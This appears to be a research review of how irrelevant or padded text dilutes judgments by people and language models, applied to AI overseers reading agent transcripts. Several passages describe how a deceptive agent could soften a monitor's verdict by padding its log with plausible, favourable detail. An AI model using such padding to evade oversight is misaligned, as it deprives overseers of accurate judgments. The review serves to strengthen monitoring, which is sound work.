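The students' written thoughts suggest that they found reasons to treat the irrelevant details as relevant. One student read Robert's longest relationship, two months, as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third decided that someone who plays sport now and then must have plenty of energy, which would help his grades. Tetlock and Boettger had coders rate the complexity of these notes on a seven-point scale. When students received irrelevant details about Robert, the notes of accountable students averaged 2.10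 and those of the others 1.50. When they received only his study hours, both groups averaged about 1.4. Among students who received irrelevant details, those who wrote more complex notes also made milder predictions (a correlation of −0.46). Complexity seems to explain only part of the link between accountability and milder predictions, because controlling for it weakened the link but left much of it.

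The experimenters had told all the students that they might not find the information useful and did not have to use it. This evidently had little effect on the accountable group, who expected to be interviewed about how they had used the information.

The exact percentages probably wouldn't replicate, since the groups were small and a later attempt to replicate the grade task failed. The claim about trivia is more plausible as a description of how people behave when they expect questions. An overseer who must write a rationale for every verdict has a reason to comment on every part of the transcript, and there is more to comment on in a long one.

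Dropping the requirement would also have a downside, because accountable students made better use of good evidence. With two more facts pointing the same way, their abuse ratings reached 3.65, compared with 2.65 for the other students. A duty to explain would therefore help an overseer most when nearly everything in the transcript bears on the verdict, and do the most harm when one telling action sits among a hundred routine ones.

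Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to stop at details people couldn't connect to the judgment. Nobody could use methane storms on Jupiter to predict a student's grades, for example, and anyone who mentioned them would seem irrational. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted to soften an overseer's verdict would gain little from adding random text. Plausible detail, such as a paragraph on why it chose one testing library over another, would work better because it would give a conscientious overseer something to interpret.

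### Auditors looking for fraud

Unlike students predicting grades, auditors are trained in what to ignore and practise on real companies. *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992) was the first study to test whether this keeps irrelevant details from affecting their judgments. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) describes the design. Auditors read about a client, then about events that raised or lowered the risk of fraud, mixed with working papers on unrelated matters, and estimated how much the risk had changed. Separately, they rated the same events without the working papers. They reported smaller changes in risk when the irrelevant papers were present.

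In a 1997 follow-up, Hoffman and Patton gave each auditor six short cases. To test the effect of accountability, they told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced colleagues and promised the rest anonymity. Irrelevant information lowered both groups' fraud estimates by similar amounts. The accountable auditors gave higher estimates overall, presumably because a false alarm is easier to explain than a missed fraud. An overseer who responded this way would catch more bad cases but also reject more sound ones.

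Glover, in the same year, also found no effect of accountability on dilution among auditors. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, did find an effect among internal auditors, on both the frequency and the size of dilution. The results may differ because accountability helps only people who know which information to ignore. In the working paper *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, professional auditors thought fraud was less likely when the client was likeable, although likeability is irrelevant to fraud risk. Knowing in advance that they would have to explain their judgment reduced this error only among auditors who had assessed fraud risk before. The client's likeability influenced how less experienced auditors interpreted evidence about management. Effort seems to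 help people who can already tell relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence, but it may just lead others to produce more elaborate reasons for using irrelevant evidence.

Glover also found that time pressure reduced dilution, apparently because hurried auditors filtered out the irrelevant material. Perry cites other studies in which time pressure made auditors less effective, and suggests that moderate pressure improves attention while heavy pressure impairs it. In Perry's own survey of 149 auditors and other accountants, irrelevant client information lowered judgments of high-risk cases and raised judgments of low-risk ones. A heavier workload seemed to strengthen this effect and reminders of the official auditing standards seemed to weaken it, but neither result was consistently significant.

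Kemmelmeier cites auditors as evidence against the conversational account. Auditors must allow that a client may be lying, so they should not expect to hear only helpful and relevant things, yet irrelevant facts still dilute their judgments. The argument is weaker than it looks for the laboratory studies, because the facts usually come from someone other than the client. In the experiment by Eilifsen et al., for example, the irrelevant facts are what "your assistant indicates" about the clients, and people expect an assistant to pass on what matters. Kemmelmeier bases the claim that dilution occurs outside the laboratory on *A cognitive footprint in archival data* (Waller and Zimbelman, 2003), which looked for it in the field.

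### Which details weaken a suspicion, and which strengthen it

Eilifsen et al. also varied whether the irrelevant facts made the client look good or bad. Their participants were 108 graduate auditing students, 70 of whom already worked as auditors. Each read a case with three signs of fraud, judged how likely fraud was, then read three irrelevant facts and judged again. Favourable facts lowered the judged likelihood by 25 percentage points when participants answered with a probability, but by only 8 points when they answered with a frequency (how many companies like this one would turn out to be fraudulent). Unfavourable facts raised the frequency answers by 5 points.

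Some facts in the experiment were not clearly irrelevant. Seven experienced audit managers had sorted the facts beforehand and often disagreed. Eilifsen et al. therefore ran a second experiment with facts that plainly had nothing to do with fraud. The frequency format again reduced the effect of the favourable facts.

It is harder to tell whether the drop made the auditors less accurate. The figures in the case imply a probability of about 8% before the three signs of fraud are taken into account. Participants who answered with probabilities started an average of 54 percentage points away from that, so their typical answer was around 60%. The signs of fraud justify some of the gap, but nobody has worked out how much. Irrelevant details could bring an overseer who overreacts at first closer to the truth, but relying on this would be rash.

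Peters and Rothbart's findings on typicality would explain why unfavourable facts raised suspicion, if those facts made the client look more like a fraudulent company. Hackenbrack's results fit this explanation less well. When the events in the case pointed toward fraud, favourable and unfavourable irrelevant papers both diluted the auditors' judgments more than neutral papers did. This may be because an unflattering fact need not be typical of fraud. Slow deliveries make a company look badly run, which may make it seem less like a clever swindler. Neutral facts may have less effect because people pass over them. Eilifsen et al. cite a 2004 study by LaBella and Koehler to support this.

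These results suggest that the tone of padding matters as well as its length. Bare status messages might have little effect on an overseer's suspicion. An agent that mentioned its careful backups and courteous messages to colleagues would supply the kind of favourable detail that influenced the auditors most. Eilifsen et al. point out that dishonest clients also have an incentive to supply such detail.

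If people judge by resemblance, then reminding them what wrongdoing looks like could make irrelevant details influence them more. Wood tested this in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* with 140 senior auditors from the largest accounting firms. They all read a case about a textbook publisher, and half filled in a checklist of warning signs as they read. For some auditors, the case also included six facts that experienced auditors considered irrelevant, such as the company cutting one of its 11 holidays. These facts lowered the fraud ratings of auditors with the checklist by an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 9. Ratings by auditors without the checklist rose by 0.15, which is indistinguishable from no change.

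Wood argues that a list of warning signs describes a fraudulent company, and that auditors who compare the client with that description count everything not in it, including the holidays, in the client's favour. The statistical support is modest. The difference between the groups passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which Wood used after predicting the direction of the difference. Auditors without the checklist also showed no dilution, which conflicts with Hackenbrack's findings. Still, the result is a reason to test lists of warning signs on padded transcripts before giving them to overseers, since an overseer could tick "no" beside most of the list and feel reassured about an agent that had done one very bad thing.

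## How irrelevant text misleads a language model's reasoning

Many overseers are language models, and experiments on students and auditors don't show how irrelevant material affects these models. Researchers have mostly studied this with school arithmetic problems, where the right answer is undisputed and it is easy to check that an added sentence doesn't change it. They take problems a model can solve, add an irrelevant sentence to each, and count how many the model then gets wrong.

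Suppose Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months. She needs six bars a year, so she will spend $48. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, gave a language model this problem with an added sentence about Maria's neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model wrote that Maria buys a bar of soap every 10 months and, after further mistakes, answered $960. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

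The first answer uses a number from the added sentence. The second does not, but the model copied the sentence into its working and then left out the fact that a bar lasts two months. Irrelevant text that resembles relevant text closely enough to be used by mistake is called a distractor. A monitor reading the payment-page agent's log could make either kind of mistake. It might treat the owner's approval of some other backup as approval of the 74th call, or discuss that approval at length without mentioning the call.

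### One added sentence

Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths problems, and made 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added. They tested models on 4,000 variants from this dataset, called GSM-IC. Their main model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the variants when it worked step by step. It solved every tested variant for only 6% of the original problems.

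Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the choice of problems. The test included only problems that the model had already solved with at least one of the prompting methods, whereas the same model solved about 60% of a wider sample from GSM8K. Some of its original successes were presumably lucky, and almost any change to the wording would have turned a few of them into failures.

Comparisons between different kinds of added sentence are much less open to this objection. The table gives the model's accuracy with each kind.

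| Feature of the added sentence | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| On the same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Mentions a character from the problem | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Number of similar size to the problem's own | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The irrelevant sentence's topic mattered most, and the size of the number in it mattered least. In a problem about fairground tickets, a sentence about bus rides did more harm than one about someone's shoe size.

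Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Showing it a solved problem that contained an irrelevant sentence worked about as well (76.8%), and doing both added little (78.1%). Neither measure made the model noticeably worse at ordinary problems.

Taking a majority vote over 20 answers helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the distractor rarely put a problem beyond the model's ability. Instead, it caused errors on only some attempts, which suggests that an AI overseer should judge an important transcript more than once. Even with voting, the best prompting method failed on at least one variant of 55% of the original problems, so someone free to choose the irrelevant sentence could often have found one that caused a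 wrong answer.

### A clause that invites an operation

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) used distractors that were harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on similar problems where subtracting was correct.

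They named this test GSM-NoOp, because the added clause calls for no operation. All 25 models in the study did worse on it than on the same problems without the clause. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

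Worked examples helped much less here than in GSM-IC. When Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause, the scores of several models hardly changed, although some weaker models improved a lot. Showing eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause did not change Llama 3 8B's score and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

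Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. But some of the clauses are not clearly irrelevant. In another problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins." The literal answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person who expects speakers to mention only what matters might well do the same. Without human scores on these questions, it is hard to know how much of the drop in accuracy comes from poor reasoning and how much comes from assuming that the extra details matter.

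A distractor also makes a problem longer and adds numbers to it, and either change could cause errors regardless of what the clause means. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, controlled for both in tests of Llama-3.3-70B. For each distracting clause, they wrote a neutral one of the same length with the same numbers. The model solved 346 problems with the neutral clause but failed them with the distracting one. Since both versions had the same length and numbers, these alone cannot explain the failures. The remaining explanation is what the distracting clause seems to require the solver to do.

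Qu and Gomes also traced where in the model the mistake arises. Llama-3.3-70B processes text through 80 layers, each revising the model's internal representation of the problem. For each of the 346 problems, they copied the representation of the question from the neutral version into the distracting one at a chosen layer, then checked whether the right answer became likely again. Copying at any layer up to the 22nd fully restored the right answer's likelihood. By the 36th layer, copying had only about a tenth of that effect.

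Other tests had shown that between those two layers the model selects which operations to perform, and that it fills in the numbers at about the 40th layer. The distractor therefore corrupts the choice of operations. In the kiwi problem, a model that failed this way would read the story correctly and subtract correctly, but it would be subtracting when it should not.

As a further check, Qu and Gomes searched the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, for those that made the wrong step less likely. Doubling the output of 134 such heads corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling a similar number of heads chosen at random from other layers corrected 19%. Even an arbitrary disturbance can therefore fix some failures, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that a distracted model often gets the problem right on another try.

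### More distractors and longer reasoning

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add one irrelevant statement to each problem, while a transcript may contain hundreds. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated a set of problems called GSM-DC, each with 1 to 15 irrelevant statements. The problems describe chains of quantities. For example, a campus has three supermarkets of one kind, and a science park has one more than that of another kind. The irrelevant statements describe further quantities in the same style, often calculated from the relevant ones, but the answer never depends on them.

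A solution counted as correct only if every equation in it was right. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, but a model could get one answer in five right by guessing, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5.

Distractors did more harm when a problem needed more steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing with the number of distractors raised to a power. For Grok-3, that power rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, but the second figure does not fit the scores above. An error rate that rises from 57% to 81% while distractors increase fifteenfold implies a power of about 0.13, and a power of 0.49 would put the error rate above 100%. The direction of the trend is therefore more trustworthy than the formula.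 Adding distractors also lengthens the problem, which can itself hurt a model's reading, so we cannot attribute the whole loss to distraction.

Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably help. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always 2. They placed one to five distractors between the statement and the question, either sentences full of probabilities or pieces of code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code.

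In their written reasoning, the models commonly considered the distracting details first, came close to the simple answer, and then returned to the details. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. That habit would help an overseer reading a short, relevant record, but it could hurt one reading a long log of routine commands.

This was not true of every model. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probabilities, and with the code it improved when told to reason for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when Gema and colleagues let it choose how long to reason and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones, but it did not fall when they set the length themselves. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the DeepSeek result does not show that long reasoning caused the errors. Claude Opus 4 provides better evidence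 because its accuracy fell under both procedures.

In one version of the task, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox, and models applied the puzzles' elaborate solutions. Adding irrelevant sentences to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

### Random filler and look-alike passages

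An overseer will often read some text that is unrelated to its question and some that is related but doesn't help answer it. Research on retrieval, in which a program fetches documents and a model answers from them, suggests that the related text is the problem. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites a finding that random passages do not make answers worse, while passages that resemble useful ones do. It also cites evidence that the irrelevant passages returned by better search programs are more distracting, since they are closer to being relevant.

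Text on a related topic can also improve an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the model Llama-3.1-8B had to continue a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, and its top guesses included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the main language of Russia is Russian, its guesses shifted to Spanish. The model had misinterpreted the question, and the added sentence was relevant because it showed that the question was about literal languages, even though it gave no evidence about Argentina. For most of the models, adding text on an unrelated topic or random tokens (the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word) slightly lowered the right answer's score.

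Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of random and look-alike text in *Lost in the Noise*. They ran eleven existing tests of retrieval, reasoning, safety-related behaviour and tool use in four ways: with nothing added, with a random document, with a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, and with an AI-written passage designed to resemble the question. They removed any added text that might help. The table gives plain averages over the eleven tests.

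| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

Look-alike passages did the most harm to all three models, but random text also did harm. Its effect seems to depend on the task. In a test where the model serves customers of an online shop, a random document lowered Gemini's score from 74.8 to 70.4, and a random conversation lowered it to 40.0. A model in the middle of one conversation may easily mistake part of another for something its own customer said. Random text can therefore distract a model if it has the same form as the material the model is working on, and most entries in a log of tool calls share the same form.

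Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, overstates the damage. It is for a small model with 8 billion parameters and uses a harmonic mean, an average that one very low score can sharply reduce. The model scored 0.8 out of 100 on one test. Its plain average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Lee and colleagues also say that random text alone can make a model misbehave, but their examples are scores with look-alike passages. On a test of social stereotypes, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with a look-alike passage and only to 90.0 with a random document.

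The look-alike passages may not all have been strictly irrelevant. A passage written to resemble a question may appear to answer it, and a false answer is misleading evidence. This could explain why the losses were so large in tests where the model has to find facts in documents. Gemini's score on one of these tests fell from 87.3 to 37.4. On competition mathematics, where a passage is unlikely to supply an answer, its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

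Plausible text does more harm, most likely because a model has to work out whether to use it. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer right answers as a distractor became more similar to the question, while longer distractors did not lead to more reasoning. One small model also attended more to the distracting words when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, and a model might attend to a distractor in order to reject it. But the result fits the experiments by Qu and Gomes, in which a plausible clause led the model to a wrong step in problems that it solved when given neutral filler instead.

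The same irrelevant text can affect models differently. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gave three OpenAI models legal problems with irrelevant sentences added in blocks of 10 or 30, or scattered among the relevant facts. The models ranked differently on the clean and padded versions, and the same padding sometimes improved one model's performance while worsening another's. The evidence is weak because only three models were tested, but it is a reason to test a monitor on padded transcripts even if it was the most accurate on clean ones.

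None of these studies shows clearly whether the position of a distractor matters. GSM-IC puts the irrelevant sentence just before the question, and GSM-DC shuffles irrelevant statements among the relevant ones.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Training can help more than instructions. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 GSM-DC problems. The model solved 36% of problems with distractors when trained only on clean problems, and 78% when trained on problems with many distractors. It solved 82% of clean problems in both cases. Training with only a few distractors lowered its score on clean problems to 67%.

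The improvement mostly disappeared on problems that needed more steps than any in training, where the model trained on many distractors solved 19% and the model trained on clean problems solved 13%. A monitor trained on padded logs of one length might likewise lose much of the benefit on longer logs.

Lee and colleagues trained three open models on their own mixture of distractors. Training the models to imitate good answers usually made them worse. Rewarding right answers worked better, and adding a reward for picking out the useful passage worked best. With look-alike passages present, rewarding right answers alone raised Qwen3-4B's average score (a harmonic mean) from 24.6 to 31.5, and adding the passage reward raised it to 33.4. Special prompts made little difference to this model. The passage reward may also be useful for oversight, since a developer could similarly reward a monitor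 for quoting the actions that justify its verdict.

### How well newer models resist distraction

This weakness has largely disappeared on the original test, GSM-IC. Gema and colleagues report that the models they tested in 2025 kept high accuracy on it, even when they reasoned at length. Harder distractors still misled models from that year, as GSM-DC and the eleven tests of Lee and colleagues show.

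More capable models were not reliably more resistant to distractors. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest average score in the table without added text, but its score fell 23 points when look-alike passages were added, compared with 16 points for gpt-oss-120b. A developer choosing a monitor therefore cannot assume that a model with a high score on clean tests will be unaffected by distractors.

There appear to be no published scores on GSM-NoOp or GSM-DC for the leading models released in 2026. The study by Qu and Gomes is from September 2026, but its main model dates from 2024, and Lee and colleagues used models from 2025. Models have improved so much at mathematics since then that an irrelevant remark in a word problem, such as that a few kiwis were small, would probably not mislead the best of them. Arithmetic tests cannot show whether these models would also resist a misleading detail in a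 record of several hundred actions.

### Distraction and the dilution effect

Dilution makes people's judgments milder, whereas a model that subtracts five kiwis from 190 takes a wrong step and arrives at a definite wrong answer. If a monitor made this kind of mistake, lowering the threshold for flagging transcripts might not help, because the monitor could be fully confident that an innocent explanation applied.

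Some results look more like dilution. Lee and colleagues added as many as ten look-alike distractors to each question and found that models became steadily less certain as the number grew. But the researchers measured uncertainty about which word to write next, at the points in the text where it was highest. A model could be unsure of its wording, or hesitate between two lines of reasoning, without holding a milder opinion about the answer.

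Gema and colleagues' grade-prediction test is the closest to a classic dilution task. They gave models details about 500 real students, including study time, sleep and stress levels, and asked them to predict each student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades, while several other details had little or no correlation. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of students with their real grades largely prevented this.

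The shift resembles both averaging and the behaviour of Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students. Unlike Robert, the students in this test have real grades, so the predictions can be checked, and the extra thinking made them worse. However, Gema and colleagues did not ask for predictions from study time alone, so we can't tell whether the other details pulled the predictions toward the middle.

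No published study appears to have given language models the classic human dilution tasks with beads, invented students or fraud cases. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) lists 38 biases that researchers had tested in these models, and dilution is not among them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of bias, also without a dilution task. In that study, warnings against bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment biases such as anchoring (being swayed by an arbitrary starting number), but worked well against a preference for whichever option came first. If dilution in models behaves like anchoring, telling a monitor to disregard irrelevant details could fail or even make its judgments worse.

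The bead task would be easy to run but might not reveal much, since a capable model can recognise the problem and apply Bayes' rule. A better test would be to have a model rate an agent's suspiciousness from 0 to 100, with and without irrelevant details in the log, because no formula gives that rating. Researchers would also need to include harmless logs, to tell whether the details pull all ratings toward the middle or make the model worse at distinguishing suspicious logs from harmless ones.

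## What length alone does to a language model's reading

A distractor does harm because a model uses it by mistake. Most text in a long record is too obviously irrelevant to be misused this way. No capable model would mistake a list of file names for the answer to a question about stolen passwords. To test whether such text does harm just by being there, researchers keep the question and the relevant text the same, add more and more filler, and check whether the answers get worse. The way language models combine information gives some reason to expect that filler will make the answers worse.

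### How a model divides its attention

In each layer of a language model, attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the token that receives the information, a head computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search request. For every token read so far, it computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To score each token, the head multiplies the query by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. A high score means that the key matches the query.

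The head turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then adds up the values in those proportions. The weights always sum to 1, as in the averaging rule that Lopes set out for people, so every extra token takes some weight from the rest.

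Suppose that one token in a text of *n* tokens is relevant, and that its score is higher than all the others by a gap of *g*. If the others all score 0, each contributes *e*⁰ = 1 to the total, and the relevant token's weight is

weight = *e*ᵍ ÷ (*e*ᵍ + *n* − 1).

The table gives this weight for three gaps.

| Tokens in the text | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 99.97% |
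| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% | 97% |
| 800,000 | 0.02% | 2.7% | 80% |

With a gap of 10, the relevant token gets most of the weight in a short text and almost none in a very long one. But a modest increase in the gap offsets a lot of filler. To keep the weight at one half, *e*ᵍ must equal *n* − 1, so *g* must equal ln(*n* − 1). The required gap roughly doubles, from 6.9 to 13.6, when the text grows 800-fold, from 1,000 tokens to 800,000.

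The formula also suggests why look-alike text does more harm than random text. A token with a score of 8 gets 2,981 times as much weight as a filler token with a score of 0, so a hundred tokens scoring 8 take as much weight away from the relevant text as about 298,000 filler tokens.

Real models are more robust than this single head because they have many heads in each layer, and later layers can use a relevant token that only one earlier head picked out. Training on long texts can also widen the gap. Weight on filler may do little damage if the values there are small or cancel out.

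In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that the attention weight a standard model gives any one token must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, because attention scores have an upper and a lower limit. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It concentrated its attention on the right item in sets of that size, but spread it more evenly across the items as the sets grew.

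The proof does not establish the length at which a real model starts to fail. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between each attention head's highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma models as the models processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged a little under 6 in both models. A head with a gap of 5.7 can give one token half the attention weight only in texts of up to about 300 tokens. But the widest gap in the larger model was 32.7, which would be enough to do this in a text of more than a hundred trillion tokens.

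*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic rule for the gap and studies a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With this replacement, filler of any length gets no weight if the gap is large enough.

### Where the relevant text stands

The best-known early experiments varied the position of the relevant text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), as described in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question from a set of documents, and the experimenters moved the document that contained the answer. In the other, the model looked up one entry in a long list of labelled values. Accuracy was higher when the relevant item was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. None of the models did equally well at every position.

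*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed models' trouble using information in the middle of a long text to training data that did not teach them that any part of the text can matter. It tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about passages of roughly 128 tokens placed in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training largely removed the weakness, which suggests that it is not a fixed property of these models.

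By 2025 the effect of position was hard to find on easy tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on finding one sentence in a long text. Their performance did not differ notably across the 11 positions tested. Position did matter when models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the start.

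### The same question in a longer text

*Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) was an early attempt to vary length and nothing else. Its questions required a model to combine information from two short paragraphs. One might say which room a person is in, and the other might describe that room. The researchers surrounded the two paragraphs with text from books, or with paragraphs from other examples of the same task, to make inputs of 250 to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as inputs grew within that range, although the models could accept much longer ones.

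Chroma did the same with newer models and eight input lengths, up to each model's maximum. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer was a sentence hidden among essays or scientific papers. The models did worse as the text grew, and they declined faster when the hidden sentence was worded less like the question. The better models could still answer from these sentences when the input was short, so the wording alone was not too hard for them.

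The kind of filler also made a difference. All 18 models did better, on average, when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into a random order. This is surprising, since a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma has no explanation for it. The report also mentions a test in which a model works out the final state of a list in a computer program. Padding the program with operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than padding it with print statements. By analogy, an agent's log might be harder to read if it were full of changes the agent made and then undid than if it were full of status messages.

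In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models answered from either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between two events, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, though it did. The full histories also contained some distractors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Chroma builds search tools that select text for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs hurt models' performance, but it published its code for others to check.

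Such tests are easy largely because the question and the hidden sentence share words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. A typical hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. On the harder questions, scores still fell as texts got longer when the hidden sentence stayed within the last 2,000 tokens, so its position was not the main cause.

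The attention formula offers a plausible explanation. If the question and the relevant sentence share no words, the sentence will score only a little higher than the filler. In a text of only 1,000 tokens, reducing the gap in scores from 10 to 5 cuts the relevant token's weight from 96% to 13%.

### Losses without any distraction

In all these experiments, a model might have failed because it never found the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than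 without the essays.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space. The losses were generally smaller but still substantial for the two open models they studied, Llama and Mistral. Finally, they blocked the models' attention to the filler, so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version. The filler now only separated the two. The table gives the accuracy without filler and the loss, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of blocked filler.

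| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, loss | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Distance is a likelier cause of these losses than diluted attention, which cannot explain them because the blocked tokens received no weight. Models encode how far apart tokens are, and their training may have included few examples where a question came 30,000 tokens after the facts it depends on.

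Length can also lower accuracy without adding distance between the facts and the question. In another version, Du and colleagues put the blank space before the facts, so that the facts came right before the question, as in the short version. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The blank tokens could still take a share of the models' attention. Length seems to do harm in at least two ways, and an overseer's developer might have to deal with both.

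Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 on the rest. The figures for Claude are unreliable because the rows for two quite different tasks are identical.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant text, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a harder set of document questions, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method depends on the model identifying what is relevant before it starts to reason, which is easy with a maths problem among essays and harder with a log in which any command might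 matter.

### Less checking and more confidence

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and irrelevant text can shorten that reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. All five models they tested reasoned for less time and gave fewer right answers.

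| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

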